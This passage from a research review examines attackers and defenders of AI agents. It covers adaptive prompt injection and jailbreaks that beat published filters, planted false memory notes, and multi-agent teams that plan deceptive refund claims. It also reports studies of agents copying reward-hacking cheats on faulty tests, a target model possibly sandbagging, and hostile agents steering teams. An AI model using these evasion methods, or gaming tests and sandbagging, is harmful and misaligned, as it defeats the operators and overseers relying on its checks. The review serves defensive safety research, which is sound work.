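As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied the amount of reasoning on both sides while using one model for both. Zaremba and colleagues varied the target's reasoning and the number of attempts, but they used a smaller model as the attacker and didn't vary its reasoning. *GPT-Red* also comes close. OpenAI started its attacker from GPT-5.5's weights, used GPT-5.5 among the targets in training, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could query its target more times. But in its main robustness tests, it kept the defenders at roughly the high reasoning setting.

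The missing experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. Qwen3 would be a suitable model, since researchers can turn its reasoning off or limit how long it reasons. One copy would play the dishonest customer and another the shop's agent. Each side would have a budget of 0, 500, 2,000 or 8,000 reasoning tokens per message, giving 16 combinations. Neither copy would see the other's reasoning, and a ledger would record whether the forbidden refund went through. The shop's copy would also handle honest customers, so researchers could count false refusals. About 700 conversations per combination, or roughly 11,000 in total, would usually be enough to tell a 10% success rate from 15%.

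The four combinations with equal budgets would show how F(D, D), the attacker's success, changes as both budgets grow. If it falls, reasoning favours the defender. Since unlocking the attacking copy would change its weights, researchers could add a version with a harmless goal, such as making the other copy answer 42.

They should also run the refund version with two policies, a strict 30-day limit and one that allows exceptions for hardship. Judging by Zaremba and colleagues' results, the customer's success rate would probably drop under the strict limit. It might well rise under the looser policy, because the customer's copy could use its extra tokens to invent a more convincing hardship, which the shop's copy would have no way to check.

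## Adding reflection and feedback to each side

Reflection happens between tries, when an attacker or defender works out what went wrong and changes its approach, whereas reasoning happens within a single reply. For example, the dishonest customer's model reflects when it infers from a refusal that the problem was the delivery date rather than the tone of the request.

### The loop on each side

In an iterative attack, the attacker repeatedly tries something, judges whether it worked, diagnoses the failure and revises the attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) find much the same loop behind most adaptive attacks on language models, whether a person, a search program or another model revises the attempt.

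In a matching loop, the defender detects a successful attack, diagnoses the weakness, patches it and retests. The retest has to show that the attack now fails and that legitimate requests still get through. In the shop, staff might find a bad refund in the accounts, trace it to an invented delivery date, and instruct the model to check the courier's records every time.

The attacker usually gets better feedback. The customer knows within seconds whether she has her $180, while the shop sees an approved refund that looks like any other. Suppose the shop audits one refund in fifty, chosen at random, and its auditor always recognises a lie. A false story then has to work 35 times, costing the shop $6,300, before the shop has an even chance of having caught it. Failed attacks are much easier to find in the logs, but a defender that learns only from them won't learn about the attacks that succeed.

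The attacker's loop is also faster. If the shop updates its instructions every Monday, a customer who tries once a minute can revise her story about 10,000 times between updates, so she is nearly always the last to adapt. Her advantage shrinks when success is hard to check. For example, someone who obtains forbidden technical advice may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

### Who should diagnose a failed attack

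Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested which part of the attacker's loop benefits from inside knowledge of the target. They ran attacks in simulated workplaces where AI agents handled telecoms accounts, customer records, office workflows and code. Some attacks were direct requests to the agent, and others were prompt injections. After each attempt, a program checked whether the forbidden action had happened in the simulated workplace, so alarming text alone didn't count as a success.

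After a failure, one session of a model diagnosed what had gone wrong, and the same session or another then wrote the next attempt. A session is one continuing conversation, including everything the model has read and written in it. The target's own session therefore contains its instructions, the results of its tool calls and, in some systems, its reasoning. A separate session contains only what the researchers' software passes to it. Within each comparison, the same model played every role, and only the division of work between sessions changed.

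| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attempt | All attacks | Direct requests | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

Attacks succeeded more often when the target diagnosed its own refusals. The gain was larger for prompt injections, probably because they can fail in more ways. The agent might have noticed the hostile text and ignored it, or never opened the file that contained it, and both failures can look the same from outside.

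To find out what made the target's diagnosis useful, the researchers removed only the reasoning from its session. Attack success fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7, for example, direct attacks succeeded 42% of the time when the diagnosis could use the reasoning and 25% without it. A developer that displays its model's reasoning may therefore be showing attackers what to change, even if the reasoning contains no secrets.

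Success fell sharply when the target also had to write the next attempt. Refusals explain part of the drop. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and for GPT-5.1 in the agent software OpenClaw it rose from about zero to 84.0%. But the same model in OpenAI's own agent software refused only 3.6% of the time, and its success on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6% because its proposals were worse. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), though they don't claim to know the model's motive.

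The drop was smaller with a newer model. On GPT-5.5, the best arrangement in all four tests was again to have the target diagnose and a separate session write the attacks. However, in three of the four, the target did better handling both jobs than separate sessions did. A model's reluctance to write attacks against itself may depend on the model and its safety training, so a developer shouldn't count on it.

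This is the clearest evidence so far on reflection with equal models, because no difference in capability can explain the results. But every arrangement included some diagnosis, so the study shows where diagnosis works best but not how much it improves on blind retrying. The paper also doesn't report how many attempts each attack got or how much the results vary between runs.

Results also varied a lot by kind of task. In tasks involving forbidden refunds, the target's own diagnosis made prompt injections less successful in all three main setups. In one setup, their success rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Each of these figures seems to be based on about 20 tasks. The paper also prints identical direct-attack figures under two workplaces, so some of its detailed results are probably mislabelled.

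The study tests only the attack side. The researchers reset the workplace before every attempt, so the target could not use its diagnosis to protect itself. Nobody appears to have tested the defensive version, in which a model that has just fallen for an attack explains why it complied and a second session of the same model writes the patch.

A real customer can't order the shop's model to analyse its own refusal in full, but she can ask why it refused. If the answer is that the parcel arrived 47 days ago, she knows to dispute the date. Honest customers need the same explanation, so withholding it would make the service worse. A customer who can download the same model can also read all the reasoning her copy produces.

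### Published defences against adapting attackers

Most developers have tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and let attackers adapt to each one. Success rates rose above 90% against most of them.

Two of the defences rely on instructions. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, but a search program that kept rewriting its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search program.

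Filters did little better. The search program got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. It could see each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and a real attacker might not have those scores. But many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. The filters already had more false alarms than the other defences.

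Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. This compares one program with the best result from hundreds of people, who could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

The researchers deliberately didn't limit the attackers' computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence would break, not how much computing that would take. One of their methods ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each target and used the results to update the attacking model's weights. Their results show that tests with fixed attacks provide almost no evidence of security. They don't establish an offense-defense balance, because that requires measuring how much computing it takes to break a defence. The defenders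 also had no chance to respond.

*AutoDojo* (2026) lets a model improve a prompt injection using only a few queries. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack when protecting GPT-4o-mini, but this adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. The tests differ in other ways too, but 28% for a low-effort attack and 71% for a high-effort one is roughly what one would expect if effort matters. Attacks in *AutoDojo* also worked considerably better when the user's request was vague. An agent told only to "deal with this invoice", for example, has to take some of its instructions from the invoice.

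Feedback doesn't let an attacker break every target quickly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacking system. Prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. As with repeated jailbreaks, some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and revising the attack didn't overcome the difference.

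### Checking what happened instead of what someone wrote

All the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on how a model responds to text that the attacker partly writes. A defender can instead check facts or actions that the attacker can't rewrite. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared the two approaches directly.

The researchers' agents keep notes between the steps of a task. Before adding a medical record, for example, an agent should validate its source, but it may skip this check if its notes record that the source has already been validated. The attacker plants a false note recording such a check. An existing defence called SENTINEL scans the notes for suspicious wording. The researchers' own defence uses a separate log of the checks that the agent's software has actually run, regardless of how the notes are worded. Only that software can write to the log,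 and a secret key makes tampering detectable.

SENTINEL stopped all the original false notes. The researchers then gave another model SENTINEL's list of warning signs, asked it to reword the notes, and told it after each failure whether the filter had caught the note or the note had failed to mislead the agent. Some notes in the first rewritten batch worked. In a larger test with reworded notes, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 295 of 300 trials with no defence, all 300 with SENTINEL, and none of the 300 with the log.

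The wording filter also threw out a third of the honest notes in the main test and half in a test with a popular agent framework, while the log caused no false alarms. These mistakes do less harm than refusing a customer, since the agent only repeats a check it has already done. Rahman and Kim found that an agent that always repeats the check is just as safe. If checking the courier's records takes a fraction of a second, the shop can do it every time and doesn't need a log.

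The more capable models were easier to fool. Without a defence, the reworded notes succeeded about 98% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but only 44% against the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The notes implied, rather than stated, that someone had done the check, and the small model often missed the implication. These models are all old, but the result shows how a target's better reading comprehension can help an attacker.

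The log protects only the decisions that its owner connects to it. Entries can also go out of date if the facts change after the check.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a broader version of the idea, a system called Progent that checks each action an agent attempts against a set of rules. It cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed to target Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence because the test used one small open model and a single style of adaptive attack. The researchers also warn that most results for defences of this kind come from fixed attacks.

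Limiting actions can also stop an agent from doing its job. A stricter system, CaMeL, blocked every injection in the setting it was designed for, but its agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, versus 84% for an unprotected agent. A shop could lose more money from the seven extra failures per hundred tasks than from fraud.

### Defenders that learn from attacks

A defender can get the feedback it lacks by attacking its own system. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which one agent attacks a system and reports how it got in, another patches the system, and the attacker tries again. The loop improves only the system and leaves both models' weights unchanged.

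In the first experiment, both agents ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the target was a pharmacy website with ten known flaws. By the fifth round, the defender had fixed 90% of them without breaking the site. For up to 60% of the flaws, a comparison system without an attacker produced patches that stopped the attack but broke part of the service. The version with an attacker used 18% fewer tokens in total, because precise reports of break-ins saved the defender from searching all the code.

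The second experiment used the same loop to improve a filter against jailbreaks, with a different mix of models. The filter blocked none of the attacker's goals at first and 45% by the fourth round. Successful attacks took 11.09 attempts on average, up from 1.5. False refusals stayed close to zero. This is real progress for a few dollars per round, but an attacker with up to 30 attempts still achieved more than half of its goals.

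The contrast between 90% and 45% fits the theory that defenders can fix software flaws permanently but can't list every misleading sentence, though the models and attacks also differed. The filter's results are another example of how misleading fixed tests can be. Before any improvement, the filter blocked 96% of the prompts sampled from a standard jailbreak collection but failed to block any of the adapting attacker's goals.

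Learning from past attacks can also help a defender more than thinking harder about each new one. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) studied attacks that spread a harmful task over several steps that each look harmless. GPT-4.1 played both the attacker and the agent under attack. One defence told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before every action. Another, called ToolShield, gave it written guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same simulated workplaces. The table shows the share of 483 attacks that had succeeded after one, two and three tries.

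| Defence | First try | Second try | Third try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Weigh harms and benefits | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| Guidelines from past attacks | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

Fresh reasoning worked better than the guidelines against the attacker's first attempt, but most of its advantage over no defence disappeared once the attacker had seen one or two refusals. The guidelines held up better, though neither defence was good enough to rely on. All 483 cases were attacks, so the results don't show how many legitimate requests each defence would block. Each figure comes from a single run, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

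Showing the attacker the exact text of the defence lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for each of the four defences tested this way, including the one based on weighing harms. The attacker had been succeeding by making the last step look like a natural continuation of the earlier ones. Once it had the text, it switched to arguing its way around the instructions, which made the agent suspicious.

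A skilled attacker could have ignored the extra information, so this result reflects poor judgement by GPT-4.1 and isn't a reason for defenders to publish their instructions. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, knowledge of the defence did help attackers. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

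*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives both sides a way to learn. The attacker keeps a library of ways to disguise a request, adds new ones from public sources, combines them, and revises those that fail. The defender is a filter that trains on the attacks that currently get past it.

The attacking model was Mistral 7B, which is far less capable than its targets. With up to 60 queries per request, it succeeded on 93.7% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The capability-gap curve would predict almost no success, so a library of tested methods seems able to make up for a large gap in general capability. Without reflection on failures, success fell to 81.0% and 59.0%. Removing the methods that came from public sources had a slightly larger effect, reducing success to 76.8% and 52.0%.

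The filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine collections, compared with 89.0% for the best rival. Nine in ten of its training examples were harmless, and half of those were disguised in the same ways as the attacks, so that it would learn to judge the request and not the disguise. It let through almost all ordinary questions, but on two sets of harmless prompts that tend to provoke false refusals, it wrongly blocked 2.4% and 20%. Training without the disguised harmless examples raised the 20% figure to 41%, and training with no harmless examples raised it to 75%.

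Feedback helped the defender too. Qi and colleagues tested the filter on families of attack that neither side saw in training, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26% as the filter trained. When the attacker could not adjust to the current filter during training, the final success rate was 38%. Feedback therefore lowered attack success by 12 percentage points on this test, compared with the 13 to 19 points that reflection added for the attacker against the two commercial models. However, the test attacks were fixed, and an attacker that adapted to the finished filter would probably have succeeded more than 26% of the time.

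## Adding more agents to each side

The dishonest customer could run twenty copies of her model instead of one, and the shop could have three models check each refund request. Adding agents can mean making more independent attempts, splitting one job among several agents, or adding checkers that can each block a request. In experiments so far, extra attempts and splitting the work have mostly helped attackers. Extra checkers have helped defenders, but much less when every checker is a language model.

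Twenty copies that each try once have roughly the same chance of success as one copy that tries twenty times without learning from its failures. The copies finish sooner, and if each has its own account, they get around a limit on tries per account. If the copies instead divide the work between them, each try can be better.

### A team that plans against a policy

Nakash and colleagues built a team of four agents, called CRAFT, to attack their simulated airline and shop. A policy analyser reads the customer's request and the full policy, and summarises the rules that matter. A deception planner chooses a strategy, such as a false premise for the conversation. An avoidance adviser lists true facts that the customer should leave out because they would lead to refusal. A dialogue agent then talks to the customer-service agent for up to 30 turns, following the plan but adjusting to the replies.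 In the headphone dispute, the plan might be to claim a late delivery and not mention the opened box.

To find forbidden requests, the researchers gave an agent 50 airline tasks from an existing benchmark without the airline's policy, and checked by hand which of its actions broke it. This produced 20 requests, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. They ran each one four times, so each one-try figure below comes from 80 conversations. GPT-4o played both the customer and the airline's agent.

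| Attacking system | Success with one try | Success within four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| No avoidance adviser | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| No policy analyser | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| No deception planner | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| No deception planner or avoidance adviser | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Plain customer who just asks | 42.5% | 60.0% |

The deception planner and the policy analyser account for most of the gain. Removing the avoidance adviser reduced the gain by only 2.5 percentage points, or two conversations in 80. Removing both the adviser and the deception planner seems to reduce the gain less than removing the deception planner alone, which is probably chance and shows how imprecise these figures are.

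Planning helped the attacker more than repetition. The full team succeeded more often with one try than the plain customer did with four. Planning probably also takes less compute, since the helpers prepare a plan before the conversation starts, while each extra try is another conversation of up to 30 turns. As with repeated jailbreaks, the plain customer's extra tries helped less than the simple formula predicts (60% success within four tries instead of 89%), so more copies of the same attacker would keep failing on the hardest requests.

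It's less clear that the attacker needs several agents to plan. The plain customer didn't have the policy, and no version in the table gave a single agent both the policy and the instructions to plan. The reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested planned their own attacks, and most did well, so a newer model might not need the helpers. CRAFT's helpers also ran on Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment didn't only pit copies of GPT-4o against each other.

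The benefit also varied between models. With Llama 3.3 as both customer and airline agent, the full team raised success from 28.7% to 60.0%, but success stayed at 48.5% with GPT-4o-mini in both roles. The team was also much less effective against a simple rule. In the retail test, the agent had to verify the customer's identity before any sensitive action, and had a tool to do so. GPT-4o broke this rule in only 2.5% of conversations with a GPT-4o attacker using the full team, and never with the plain customer.

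Nakash and colleagues also tested three defences on five models, with GPT-4o as the attacker. Telling the model that the policy outranks the customer's messages helped little. Repeating the policy before every reply helped more, and repeating only the relevant parts, picked out by a policy analyser like the one on the attacking team, helped most. But the benefit faded over repeated attempts, and the full attacking team still succeeded more than 80% of the time within four tries against the best defence.

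### A team that judges one answer

AutoDefense, an earlier system, similarly divides the defender's work among several agents, which examine a model's answer before the user sees it. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) compared three versions. In the simplest, one agent judges the answer. In the two-agent version, an analyser works out the intention behind the answer and guesses the original question, and then a judge decides. The three-agent version splits the analyser's job between two agents.

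Each version judged the same 1,170 answers, which GPT-3.5 had given to three kinds of jailbreak prompt. GPT-4.1 determined which answers were really harmful. The table combines the results for all three kinds of prompt.

| Defending agents | Harmful answers let through (of 521) | Harmless answers blocked (of 649) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 (3%) | 337 (52%) |
| Two | 147 (28%) | 73 (11%) |
| Three | 211 (40%) | 24 (4%) |

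Larger teams missed more attacks and blocked fewer harmless answers in Wit and Pang's counts, although their abstract concludes that multi-agent systems improve resistance to jailbreaks. The results are easy to misread because the paper treats a harmless answer as the "positive" case, so a "false positive" is a harmful answer that got through.

One likely reason for the result is that the extra agents had no veto and only supplied analysis to a single judge. Missed attacks increased most for a jailbreak that makes the model give an ordinary answer, often a refusal, and then a second answer without restrictions. A single agent let through 6 of the 215 harmful answers of this kind, while three agents together let through 139. Wit and Pang suggest that the refusal at the start confused the agents, and that dividing the task made them overlook the answer as a whole. The versions also had different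 instructions, so the number of agents may not be the only cause.

The harmless answers in this test were replies to jailbreak prompts, not to honest customers, and many were presumably refusals, so blocking them would do a shop little harm. On this evidence, the shop would do better with the single strict agent, though it should first check how many honest requests that agent blocks. The single agent is also cheaper to run. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, notes that verification and monitoring agents add computing, communication and coordination overhead.

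### Several checkers with a veto

Extra checkers are more useful when each one can block a request by itself. Suppose a checker misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 2% |
| Three copies that make the same mistakes | 20% | 2% |
| Three independent checkers, any flag blocks | 0.8% | 5.9% |
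| Three independent checkers, two flags needed | 10.4% | 0.1% |

The 0.8% is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, and the 5.9% is 1 − 0.98³. Requiring two flags protects honest customers but gives up most of the extra security.

Real checkers usually fall somewhere between copies and independence. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two checkers that each miss 20% will together miss 4% if ρ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1.

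*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 actions that a safe system should stop an AI agent from taking. The checkers were several language models and a set of 174 fixed text patterns. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 59 of the actions, or 10.5%. If their mistakes were independent, about six actions would get past both models, but 29 did. Adding a third Claude model, Sonnet, reduced the number that got past every checker only to 26. When Opus was paired with the text patterns instead, seven actions got past both, even though the patterns alone missed more actions than Opus did.

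Using models from different companies helped little once Yang stopped counting referrals to a human as successful blocks. This fits other research showing that such models often make the same mistakes. Fixed patterns make different mistakes from the models, but their developers had used most of the test cases to tune or patch them. The patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, mainly cloud systems. Yang's test also had no attacker adapting to the checkers, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

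Added layers seem to help much less against an adaptive attacker. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old and weakly protected model, and gave the attacker information about them. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A guard model trained to classify requests and answers cut this to 3% alone, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%.

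The other six safeguards did much less. The attacker succeeded 57% of the time against all six together, compared with 65% against the best of them alone. If the six had failed independently, at the same individual rates, the attacker would have succeeded only about 14% of the time. Combining them added little because most of them barely affected the attacker's prompts.

The full set of seven safeguards also refused 83% of harmless prompts, while the guard model alone refused 26%. Of every 100 harmless prompts, the full set refused 23 that no single safeguard refused, because some safeguards change the model's responses and so affect the other safeguards. When a model rewrote its own attack prompts, it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, rather than 3%, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

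Attackers also gain less from extra copies that fail on the same requests, as in the airline results. But a failed try usually uses only a little computing, while an extra checker can wrongly block honest customers. A shop that already has one good model checking messages would probably gain more from checking the courier's records than from adding two more models that read the same messages.

### When one member is hostile

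Adding defending agents also gives the attacker more ways to get in. If she gains control of one agent, perhaps through a prompt injection, it may mislead the others. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, so the hostile and honest members had the same weights. In one attack, the hostile agent gradually steers the discussion away from the user's problem and towards a different one. On a programming test, the team's accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, although the hostile agent's share of the team had halved. More rounds of discussion also lowered accuracy.

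Xie and colleagues didn't report results for honest teams of three and six. A larger honest team might also do worse, because its members have more messages to read and more suggestions to reconcile. The hostile agent may therefore not explain the whole drop.

The way a team communicates affects how much damage a hostile member can do. The same attack lowered programming accuracy by 33 points when the agents discussed the problem as equals and voted, by 16 when a coordinator assigned the work, and by 14 when the agents worked in a hierarchy. The study's best detector, which looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality, found between 56% and 78% of hostile agents, depending on the attack and the team's structure. Against another attack, removing suspected agents raised accuracy by about 10 points in several settings but lowered it on the programming test, perhaps because the team lost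 a worker.

In larger groups, the share of hostile agents seems to matter much more than the total number of agents. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs, remembered their last five meetings, and had instructions that rewarded matching their partner's choice. Hostile agents always dismissed the alert. The table shows how likely the honest agents were to dismiss a borderline alert.

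| Hostile share | 12 agents | 24 agents | 48 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| One third | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| One half | 69% | 68% | 67% |

The researchers could forecast these shifts before the attack. They first watched the group without hostile agents and measured how an honest agent's choice depended on the number of dismissals in its memory. Suppose that k of N agents are hostile and that honest agents dismiss with probability m. The chance that an honest agent's next partner dismisses is then

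(k + (N − k − 1)m) / (N − 1).

This chance determines how many dismissals honest agents will remember, which changes m. The forecast is the value of m at which the two agree. With four hostile agents among 12, the forecast was 66% and the measured figure was 63%. All ten forecasts, for different group sizes and shares of hostile agents, were too high, by at most four percentage points.

By this account, one hostile agent should matter less as a group grows, but the opposite happened in the programming teams. The task may explain the difference, since a hostile agent in an open discussion can redirect everyone's work, while here it can only vote and influence its partners. The difference may also arise because there was no comparison with honest programming teams.

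A clear policy protected the group much better. When a rule explicitly forbade dismissing alerts with missing records, honest agents broke it about 1% of the time without an attack and about 5% of the time when six hostile agents among the 12 argued for dismissal. In the borderline case, average behaviour returned close to normal after the researchers replaced the hostile agents, even after 30 rounds of pressure. All these results come from one small model in a game that rewarded conformity, so other groups could be harder or easier to influence.

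### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy a teammate that nobody has told them to follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the agents were told not to cheat to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

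Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. The record may have encouraged cheating just by showing agents code that passed the test. But approval also mattered, since adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. It isn't clear how long the habit lasts. In a separate experiment, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation. On that problem, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat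 and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

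A shop whose refund agents learn from a shared list of approved refunds could have a similar problem. If one false story is approved, the other agents could become more likely to accept similar ones, and adding agents would then help the customer. Vaid tested only programming problems, but a related problem has occurred in mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

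It's harder to tell how much agents influence one another outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested. The agents probably found the message board where this happened only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

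Models also differ greatly in how readily they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's cases and reported the faulty test every time. Other Claude models may not do the same, and the result may not hold on other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

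## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Training a defender against a fixed attack program makes it better at resisting that program. In joint training, the attacker also learns, and each model improves by competing with the other. For example, a shop could train one model to invent refund scams while its customer-service model learns to spot them. Each round would start with a better scammer. Joint training changes both models' weights, whereas a loop in which one agent reports a break-in and another patches the vulnerability does not.

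Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025. Each round starts with a seed request, which is harmful half of the time. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting the seed so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. The model reasons before writing in both roles, but neither role has access to the other's reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then judges whether the request and the answer were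 each harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

The defender's main reward has two parts, one for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when it should. This table shows the main cases, with each part worth one point for illustration.

| Request | Defender's reply | Avoiding harm | Refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
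| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of the total, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. It also gets a bonus for keeping the seed's original intent, and both roles get a bonus for using the right format. The defender can't win by refusing everything, because some requests are harmless.

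Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game in which every refusal earns zero. The guarantee holds at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender must average at least zero at equilibrium, because it could get zero by refusing everything. If any request, even one the attacker never sends, would get a reply worth less than zero on average, the attacker could do better by sending only that request, so the strategies would not be in equilibrium. Every possible request must therefore get a reply worth at least zero on average, which is the theorem's criterion for safety.

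Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and the measured gains fall well short of the guarantee. Disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 74.2% of the time before training and 37.2% afterwards. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 95%" seems to come from undisguised requests to Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Training helped less against attackers that adapt to the target's replies. One that plans whole conversations still succeeded against the trained Qwen 66% of the time, down from 76%.

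Training against an attacker that learned helped the defender. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks instead, WildJailbreak requests still succeeded 50.5% of the time.

### The trouble with shared weights

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that always refusing can also be an equilibrium of the simplified game. If the attacker sends only requests that have no safe and useful answer, the defender can't earn more than zero. A defender that refuses everything earns at least zero whatever the attacker sends, so neither side has a reason to change. An ideal defender that answers every harmless question well can also be at equilibrium with the same attacker. Harmless questions never come up in either case, so the guarantee doesn't mean that honest customers will get useful answers.

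This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't apply to the rewards in the table. Under those rewards, an attacker facing a defender that always refuses would do better by sending harmless requests, and the defender would then do better by answering them.

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one set of weights for both roles. Let r be the defender's reward, π the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and ∇ the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest. The combined update from one exchange is then

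r × [∇ log π(reply | attack) − ∇ log π(attack)].

If the defender resists, r is positive, so the update makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack works, r is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Both changes apply to the same weights. The formula credits each role only for the text it wrote. If it also credited each role for its opponent's text, the two updates would be exact opposites and would cancel out.

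A step that trains the defender therefore changes the attacker as well. For a small step of size η, the attacker's expected reward changes by about

η × (∇J_A · ∇J_D),

where J_A and J_D are the expected rewards of the attacker and the defender. The product is positive if the same changes to the weights help both roles, and negative if changes that help the defender hurt the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the roles settle into a compromise, which they call self-consistency, and that the attacker stops putting real pressure on the defender.

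The algebra shows that the roles can interfere with each other, but not that the interference must be serious. The model gets different instructions in each role, and a large network can learn to respond differently to them, much as one model can write both French and Python. Even an attacker with its own weights would learn to drop attacks that fail. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how serious the interference is.

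La Malfa and colleagues address this by freezing the original model and giving each role an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the larger adapters they tested add about 2% more parameters. Attackers trained each way then rewrote 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, as judged by GPT-5.4.

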